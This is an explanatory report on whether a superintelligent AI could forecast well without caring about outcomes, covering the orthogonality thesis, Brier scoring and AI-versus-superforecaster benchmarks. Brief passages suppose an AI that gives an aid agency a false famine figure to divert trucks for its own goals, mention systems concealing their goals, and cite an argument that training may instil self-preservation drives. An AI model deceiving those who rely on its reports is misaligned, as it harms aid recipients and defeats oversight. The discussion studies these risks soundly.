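# Whether a superintelligent AI could have excellent judgment without caring about outcomes

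## The question and its terms

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. AI safety researchers have mostly studied what such an intellect would want and what it would do to get it. A narrower question is whether a system could have better judgment than any person, meaning that it is better at working out what is true and how likely uncertain events are, without caring what happens to anyone.

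Suppose an aid agency asks an AI system how likely famine is to break out in a particular district of Sudan within six months. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) lists Sudan among the hotspots of highest concern. People can later check whether famine occurred, because the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) sets thresholds for famine, the worst of its five phases. The Independent gives these as at least 20% of the population facing extreme food shortages, 30% of children acutely malnourished, and two people in every 10,000 dying of hunger, a rate that the IPC counts per day. The AI system analyses conflict records, satellite data on crops and weather, market prices and food surveys, which are the usual inputs to such models according to *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*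 (2026). It answers 30%. The agency then asks how likely rainfall in the same district is to pass 40 millimetres in August. The system approaches this question in exactly the same way and answers 55%. Over hundreds of such questions, its probabilities match what happens more closely than those of the best human analysts.

The 30% is the system's credence, meaning the probability it assigns to a claim. A human analyst would probably treat the two questions differently. She might recheck the famine estimate, or find it hard to stop thinking about it. The dispute is over whether any part of that difference helps her get the answer right.

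Forecasting tests already score questions by the same rule, whatever the stakes. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, drew questions from a database of political conflict, share prices, economic statistics and prediction markets, and scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and what happened. A forecast of 30% for an event that then occurs receives a penalty of 0.49, whether the event is an outbreak of violence or a rise in a share price. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now do about as well on this test as superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. In a separate contest, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval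 Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. These results don't show whether the systems themselves are indifferent to outcomes, because a system could take account of the stakes and still score well under a rule that doesn't include them.

Button (2026), writing for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, says that AI cannot replace the local expertise, accountability and contextual understanding behind the network's work. A system without expertise and context would forecast less accurately, though more or better data might supply them. Accountability is different because it concerns who answers for a famine that nobody predicted, and a forecast can be accurate even if nobody is accountable for it.

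### Judging well and caring

In this report, good judgment has four parts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, famine occurs in about 30% of the districts to which it gives a 30% chance of famine. Resolution is how far forecasts separate cases where an event is likely from cases where it is unlikely. A forecaster that gave every district the long-run average probability of famine could be well calibrated, but it would have no resolution and couldn't help anyone decide where to send food.

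Evidence-independence means weighing reports by how independent they are of one another. If four agencies report a collapse in grain supplies using a figure from the same market survey, the system should count the four reports as one piece of evidence. Breadth of perspective is the range of hypotheses, models and points of view that a thinker can represent accurately and apply to a question. A high official harvest figure may reflect a good harvest or a government that inflates its yields, a practice that one specialist described to The Independent. A forecaster with breadth would give weight to both explanations.

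Two further capacities have to do with caring. Stakes-sensitivity is responding to how much good or harm depends on being right. In food security, for example, missing a famine will usually do far more damage than raising a false alarm. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026) gives avoiding damaging errors as a reason for agencies to use these tools carefully. A system may respond to such harms because it cares about them, or only because an operator entered them as numbers. Compassion is recognising suffering and being moved to relieve it. The rainfall-style famine forecaster may recognise suffering, at least in the sense of classifying a district correctly, but it is not moved to relieve it.

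Caring about outcomes is a broader notion than compassion. It means having preferences about how the world turns out that guide what one does, whether or not any feeling accompanies them. A system that reroutes food convoys because it prefers fewer deaths cares about outcomes in this sense, and so does a system whose actions are guided by a preference for more deaths.

### Conceivable, buildable, likely

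The question of whether an AI could have excellent judgment without caring about outcomes combines three claims. The first is that such a system is conceivable, meaning that its description contains no hidden contradiction. The second is that people could build one with finite computers and methods they can find. The third is that the kind of training AI companies now use would tend to produce one.

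Each of these claims supports the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. If ordinary training tends to produce excellent judges that don't care about outcomes, then people can build them, and if people can build them, the idea is coherent. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style entry on whether intelligence limits the goals an agent can have, points to mathematical formulas for agents that pursue whatever goal someone writes into them. These agents need so much computing power that they would be larger than their environments. Such a formula is good evidence that a design is consistent, but very weak evidence that an engineer could build anything like it, and no evidence of what a company's next training run will produce.

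The difference between what people could build and what they would get by default matters just as much. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. They propose it partly because they think the usual training methods don't produce such a predictor. They argue that a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly also learns to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human feedback then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. If they are right on both counts, an indifferent predictor is possible, but ordinary training does not produce one. The paper gives requirements and semi-formal arguments but no finished algorithm for preparing the training data, so the claim that people could build the predictor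 still rests on argument.

If every chatbot on the market expressed concern for people in Sudan, that would be some evidence of what developers train for, but very little evidence about whether an unconcerned system would forecast worse. The chatbots' statements might also misrepresent their goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the goals of complex systems are hard to detect, and harder still if a system has reason to conceal them. The same paper cautions against inferring that something is probable because it is possible. It finds that many known examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries the wrong goal from its training into a new setting, depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error that predictions of catastrophe require. Even if that assessment is wrong, a claim about which goals AI systems will have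 needs more evidence than a proof that those goals are possible.

If someone showed that excellent judgment without caring about outcomes is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, then no one could build an AI that has it, either deliberately or by accident during training. Failing to build one would show much less, because the method might be at fault.

### Three ways of not caring

"Indifferent" can describe quite different systems, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

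A system may have no preferences over outcomes. When asked about the district, it returns a probability without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues call their proposed predictor disinterested for this reason. Such a system could still reason about the aims of others. It could predict, for example, that a militia will block the road to the district, and why.

A system may instead have preferences that ignore the welfare of others. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines artificial minds whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A paperclip maximiser cares a great deal about outcomes. It also has a use for accurate beliefs, since a mistake about steel supplies or human politics could leave it with fewer paperclips. Its credence that famine will strike might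 therefore be excellent, but its report to the aid agency might still be unreliable, because it would choose what to say for the effect on paperclips. It would have a reason to give a false figure if doing so would divert trucks to where it wanted them.

It is also possible to know what matters to others without being moved by it. Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about value, and that needs no special flaw in its mind to stay unmoved. In a milder human case, a confidence trickster may understand exactly what it will mean to a victim to lose her savings. This kind of detachment concerns how knowledge relates to motive, so it can be found in a paperclip maximiser or in a predictor with no preferences at all. The famine forecaster could have it too, if it could accurately identify what parents in the district fear and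 what they would give up for food.

The differences affect which objections apply. One possible objection is that all inquiry needs a goal, because a thinker that wanted nothing would have no reason to look into one thing over another. This would apply to a predictor without preferences but not to the paperclip maximiser, which has a goal and plenty to find out. Another is that a mind unmoved by suffering has not fully understood it, which would apply to all three kinds of system. It is less clear that this objection applies to their forecasts, because a system might predict deaths from grain prices and road closures without that understanding.

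### How the question differs from the orthogonality thesis

Most discussion of intelligence and values in AI starts from the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows for some weak constraints. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky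 also treats it as a claim about which designs are possible. These include both AIs that make paperclips and kind AIs, and the thesis does not settle which of them anybody will build.

The thesis is closely related to the question of whether an AI could have excellent judgment without caring about outcomes. It falls short of answering that question in two respects, though many readers will think it does answer it.

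First, Bostrom's thesis pairs intelligence with goals. Every point on his graph represents an agent that wants something, even if only to count sand, and so has a motive to get its facts straight. One could therefore accept the whole thesis and still doubt that a system with no preferences at all would form good beliefs or keep improving them. The famine forecaster example is about whether forming good beliefs requires caring about anything, which is a different question from Bostrom's about what a capable agent might care about.

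The other shortfall comes from Bostrom's narrow definition of "intelligence". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man need not be unintelligent, since his prediction and planning could be faultless. Similarly, he says an agent might reason impeccably about means and ends but lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. This protects his thesis by setting aside much of what people may mean by excellent judgment. A critic can accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still insist that it judges some matters badly.

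Rejecting the thesis would not settle the question either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are inseparable, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, such learners must value something, but they might value only themselves.

Philosophers also debate how knowledge relates to concern for others without asking which goals an agent could have. Heidarifar (2025), in *Education a thin concept with a thick skin*, rejects the view that intellectual and moral virtues share a single source of motivation, and concludes that a person can have the intellectual virtues without being morally virtuous or caring. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, starts from Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, which is knowledge of a thing through experiencing it rather than knowledge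 of truths about it. He argues that a lack of such knowledge can explain why people care too little about the suffering of others. On his view, empathy improves what a person knows. If Atiq is right, the forecaster might perfectly predict which districts of Sudan fall into famine and still lack a kind of knowledge about famine that a hungry child has. It is much less clear that this lack would ever make a forecast wrong.

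## Calibration and forecasting resolution

To judge the famine forecaster's probabilities, someone has to compare many of them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. ForecastBench also uses it. The score is the mean of (f − o)² across all questions, where f is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1.

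### How the score splits into parts

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the Brier score breaks down as follows:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, the scorer groups the questions by the probability the forecaster gave them. Reliability is the squared gap between a group's probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the groups and weighted by group size. Despite its name, lower reliability is better, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the squared gap between the share of events that happened in a group and the share that happened overall, averaged in the same way. It is subtracted, so more resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

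Suppose that harvests fail in 40 of 100 districts, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. One forecaster gives every district a 40% chance of failure. These forecasts are calibrated, since 40% of the harvests do fail, but they have no resolution and score 0.24. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance to 40 districts, where 36 harvests fail, and a 1 in 15 chance (about 7%) to the other 60, where 4 fail. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated. The first group contributes 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.1 to resolution and the second contributes 0.6 × (1/15 − 0.4)² ≈ 0.067, so the score is 0.24 − 0.167, or about 0.073.

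A third forecaster sorts the districts in the same way as the second but says 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 1 in 15 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.24 | 0.080 |

The third forecaster is overconfident and incurs a small penalty for it. Anyone who had its record could correct this by reading its 100% as 90% and its 0% as 7%. Nobody could improve the first forecaster in the same way, because its answers don't distinguish one district from another. Resolution requires information about the particular case, and getting that information is most of the work of forecasting.

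### Why the true credence scores best

A forecaster might report a probability r that differs from its credence p. Given its credence, its expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero if the forecaster reports its credence and positive otherwise. If its credence in famine is 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%.

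A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true credence gets the best expected score. Karger and colleagues describe the Brier score as strictly proper, meaning that every other report has a worse expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and the outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 30% and only 0.30 from reporting 0%. It would do best to report a 0% chance of famine in every district where it thought famine less likely than not, which would make it useless for early warning.

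The argument assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event, as a famine warning might if it brought in food. It also assumes that the forecaster has nothing to gain from its report except the score. A paperclip maximiser that could divert trucks by reporting a false figure would accept a worse score to do so.

### What the score leaves out

The Brier score uses only the forecast probability and the outcome, so it scores a forecast about a famine the same way as one about a wet August. A scorer could multiply each penalty by the importance of the question, but that weighting isn't part of the formula.

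This can produce rankings that most people would find perverse. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 99 about rainfall and one about a famine that then occurs. The first gives the famine a 30% chance and the second gives it 1%, so their penalties on that question are 0.49 and 0.98. Averaged over 100 questions, the difference is about 0.005. If the second forecaster's average penalty on the rainfall questions is 0.005 lower, the two rank level, even though only the first gave a serious warning of the famine.

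So the standard measure of calibration and resolution doesn't depend on whether a forecaster cares about outcomes. Two forecasters who give the same answers get the same score, even if one is desperate to prevent famine and the other is indifferent to it. But the score doesn't show whether anything could acquire the skill without caring. Similarly, a stopwatch doesn't measure how much a runner wants to win, but someone with no interest in running might still be unable to run a four-minute mile. Perhaps only a forecaster that minded being wrong about famine would keep looking for the market survey that everyone else had missed.

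The way people build forecasting bots is some evidence on this. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, entered its own bots in a tournament in early 2026 and used the same prompt for every yes-or-no question. In the prompt, the model is a professional forecaster at a job interview and is given the question's background and a summary of the news. It has to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not come about. It is also reminded that the world usually changes slowly, but it is not told to consider who would be hurt. The best of these bots finished in the top 20 of 173, so a system can forecast fairly well without being told to consider the stakes. This evidence is limited because the underlying models learned from human writing, much of it by people who cared deeply about what they were describing. The models may have picked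 up habits of attention that those writers could have learned only by caring.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

The skill of AI forecasters matters here because if they were much worse than people, the reason might be that they lacked something that caring provides. The two main comparisons of AI and human forecasters are ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments.

ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated data, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first round, in July 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model (p < 0.001), and the leading models did only about as well as the median member of the public. The benchmark now reports results on a scale that the research group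 Epoch AI describes as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The two calibrated forecasters in the harvest example would get 51% and 73% before any adjustment for difficulty.

The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that some AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The highest-ranked of these, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but that doesn't prove the accuracy is equal. The 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially, and the institute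 says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events, while dataset questions favour a machine that can look up many figures quickly.

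In FutureEval, people and bots answer the same questions over the same period. In the spring 2026 round, according to Metaculus, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' answers. The professionals scored an average of 1.25 points more per question than the bots, with a 95% interval from a bot lead of 2.37 to a human lead of 4.87. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

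The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer round had a p-value of 0.935, according to Wilson. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. His figures for all six seasons show how recently this changed:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Was the professionals' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
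| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The choice of bots makes a large difference to a team's score. The summer team of ten was made up of the best performers, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. After a similar pattern in the spring, Metaculus suggested that the gain from each extra bot shrinks and then disappears as weaker ones join. Individual people still have an edge over individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

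Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open competition between people and bots, support the same conclusion. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, on about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a general-purpose Claude model with a news search came 33rd in the same cup, behind most of the people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In the interim standings for the summer cup on 20 August, a bot led with 660.6 points to 620.6 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, and he changed his mind on the evidence.

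Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). He thinks general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The safest reading of the results seems to be that the best systems and the best people are roughly tied on questions that resolve within a few months.

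### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are good.

Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that today's systems answer none of the questions the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how hard each set was. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

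A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought that comparing a single AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair to the AI, because a crowd's median usually beats any one member. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with a sports database or climate records could make a good start on these, and they have little in common with the questions governments and companies ask the firm.

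The most serious objection is that models may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. If a system relied on these prices, some of its accuracy would come from traders who had money at stake, so its accuracy would be weaker evidence that a system can forecast well without anyone caring about the outcome.

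In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) tested how much forecasters added to the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the 0–100% scale without the price, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 entries would look good by luck.

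The median superforecaster and Cassi's system came closest. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, both beat the market price. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, an advantage of 0.0173 with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system had an advantage of 0.0220, with a largely overlapping interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Good Judgment's worry about copying is therefore justified for most of the leaderboard but applies less to the top system, and the superforecasters also had access to the market price.

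Dominus also found that published scores from different dates are not comparable. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3, compared with 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters' answers hadn't changed, but their score fell because the benchmark's measure of overall difficulty had risen.

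The Financial Times ran a different test, on decisions about US interest rates. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market data, while the superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, when the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's had fallen below 90%. A forecast of 100% gets a perfect score if the event happens, whether or not the evidence justified certainty, so this one meeting is weak evidence of good judgment, much weaker than a longer record of beating the market would be.

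FutureEval avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Hatch correctly replies that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams and qualify by a different route, but this limits the claim that humans forecast better to one firm's forecasters. Good Judgment also wrote in July that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest by a large margin. That claim fits the results from the first half of 2025 much better than those from either season of 2026.

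The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment warns that if the new round is like the last one, it will update the human baseline without fixing the underlying flaw. The company would prefer an ongoing contest in which forecasters can revise their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

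### Is there room above the human level?

If AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, they might stop there or go far beyond. In Murphy's terms, the dispute is over how much more resolution is possible. The second harvest forecaster achieved a resolution of 0.167 out of a possible 0.24. If next month's rain and pests will decide the remaining cases, and nothing observable today indicates which way, even a superintelligent forecaster could not do better.

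Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about superintelligence in the near term, think people already forecast geopolitical events such as elections nearly as well as the randomness of those events allows. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at such forecasting, particularly when those people work in teams.

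Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. If large crowds with money at stake improve so little on a crude model, there may not be much left to predict. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The gap in Brier score between guessing 50% and the best human forecasts is about 0.04 in the sports data and about 0.13 on Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical. People have already removed about three times as much uncertainty there as a simple reading of the sports result would allow.

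Reeves and his co-authors anticipated part of this reply. They rechecked games between winning and losing teams, where the result should be easier to predict, and the best market's typical error was still 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the simple model. But these were professional teams playing under the same salary caps and drafts, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting wars or famines.

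Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond the best people. He also estimates how far it might go, using rough analogies that he doesn't ask anyone to rely on. On a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfection is 100, an AI that gained as much over the best people as markets did over Reeves's simple models would score 56. One that gained as much as computers have in chess would score about 85. For events that skilled traders put at 50% and that then happen, the first AI would have given an average probability of 54% and the second 62%.

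Even the more optimistic figure is some way short of perfect foresight. A superintelligence need not far exceed people in every domain, and short-range political forecasting could be one of the exceptions. Its advantage in judgment might then come mainly from answering thousands of questions as carefully as a human team answers one. One would expect a tie in late 2026 under either view, since a system has to reach the human level before it can exceed it. Alexander expected in July that two more years would decide the matter.

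### Rare, grave and distant events

The tests mostly measure performance on frequent events that resolve soon. FutureEval's spring questions resolved within about five months, and typical ones asked how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to go public. ForecastBench includes some questions with horizons of up to ten years, but nobody can score those yet. Dominus found that half of its market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders considered them nearly settled.

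A good overall record can hide a bad record on the questions that matter most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability on 100 occasions, 90 of them about rainfall and ten about famine. If the event happens in 25 of the rainfall cases and five of the famine cases, the total is 30 out of 100 and the forecaster's calibration looks perfect, even though famine occurred in half the cases where it was given a 30% chance. An agency could detect this by scoring famine forecasts separately, but famines are so rare that collecting enough cases might take many years.

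Forecasts of very unlikely events are even harder to evaluate. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but its expected Brier penalty rises by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008. Saying 59% when the true chance is 50% adds a hundred times as much. Even across 1,000 independent questions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens. A forecaster that said 0% every time would then get a perfect score and rank above one that gave the exact probabilities. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes false certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for saying 0% for something that then happens. But neither rule can reveal errors in forecasts about disasters during a period that had none.

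For now, the only way to check a forecast of a distant event is to see whether other forecasters agree. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that a new project would halve the rate of respiratory infections in the US by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Even though they agree, they may share a mistake that nobody will be able to confirm until 2040. When the same two systems gave a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI a chance of 1% and 2.2%, he didn't accept the figures because such an event was unlike those the systems had forecast well. He admits that it looks bad to reject their advice the first time it conflicted with his views.

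Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to unusual questions. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss proves little, since 5% events should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction is a failure of calibration. Hatch expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but says nobody has compared them with superforecasters on the hard cases in geopolitics and strategic risk, where data are sparse. That is a good reason to doubt machines in those cases, but it doesn't show that people do better, because the superforecasters' advantage there is also untested.

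An aid agency also needs conditional forecasts, which standard tests leave out. Knowing that the chance of famine is 30% is less useful than knowing what the chance would be if the agency sent 500 trucks. Alexander says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. In the real world the agency either sends the trucks or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The institute is therefore testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

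## Evidence-independence and breadth of perspective

The accuracy of a forecast depends partly on whether the forecaster notices when several reports repeat the same information, and on how many explanations of those reports it considers.

Suppose the famine forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a district's grain market has collapsed. Three aid agencies then report a collapse. Each had an 80% chance of reporting one if it had happened and a 20% chance if it hadn't, a ratio of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the first report makes them 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the agencies worked independently, each of the other two reports multiplies the odds by four again, making them 64 to 9, or about 88%. But if the other two agencies copied the first, their reports would have matched it whether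 or not the market had collapsed, so they add no evidence and the credence should stay at about 31%.

Independent reports can still agree. Three agencies that each visit the market tend to report the same thing because they saw the same market. Their reports are independent if, given what really happened, a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in another more likely.

Counting the copies as separate evidence would worsen a forecaster's expected score. Reporting 88% when the evidence supports 31% adds (0.88 − 0.31)², or about 0.32, to the expected Brier penalty, which is more than the total penalty of 0.25 for answering 50%.

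### How reports share a cause

A forecaster often won't know whether one agency copied another. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the three worked independently and that two copied the first. The chance of three reports of a collapse is then 65.6% if the market collapsed and 10.4% if it didn't, a ratio of 6.3 to 1. The forecaster's credence in a collapse rises to only 41%, much closer to the figure for copies than the one for independent reports.

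A shared cause also limits what any number of reports can establish. If there is a 5% chance that a faulty price survey would make every agency report a collapse regardless of the facts, agreement among even a thousand agencies favours the claim by at most 20 to 1. Raising the credence above 69% requires evidence that doesn't rely on the survey, such as a phone call to a grain trader.

Statisticians often represent a shared cause as a hidden quantity that affects every source. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this for groups of AI models. Each model j has a score Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j on each question, and whether it errs depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. U is the same for all the models, ξ_j is noise that affects only model j, and ρ sets how much the models share. The models err independently if ρ is 0 and have no separate noise if ρ is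 1.

In 1965, the survey statistician Leslie Kish published a formula that can be used to estimate how many independent sources a group of correlated sources is equivalent to. If the errors of n sources have an average correlation of ρ, the sources carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, ten sources are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.5.

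### AI models make many of the same mistakes

AI models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same internet text and gone through similar training. If an aid agency asks three of them about famine and they agree, their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one model's answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on many right answers anyway. Among the 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So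 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers attract people too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, on items that 100 people had also labelled. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of those people. On the main set of items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 for the human labellers across three sets of items. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

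*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions that had already resolved on Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd. By Kish's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. The real difference may be smaller, because the human figures come from earlier research and any forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities will miss in the same direction when something surprising happens. These were also older models, and they were much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

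Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a test failed together on 5.2% of the maths problems, more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. A cause that affects all the models, like the faulty price survey, would produce this pattern. But so would mistakes in the answer key, and the figure rests on only 17 problems.

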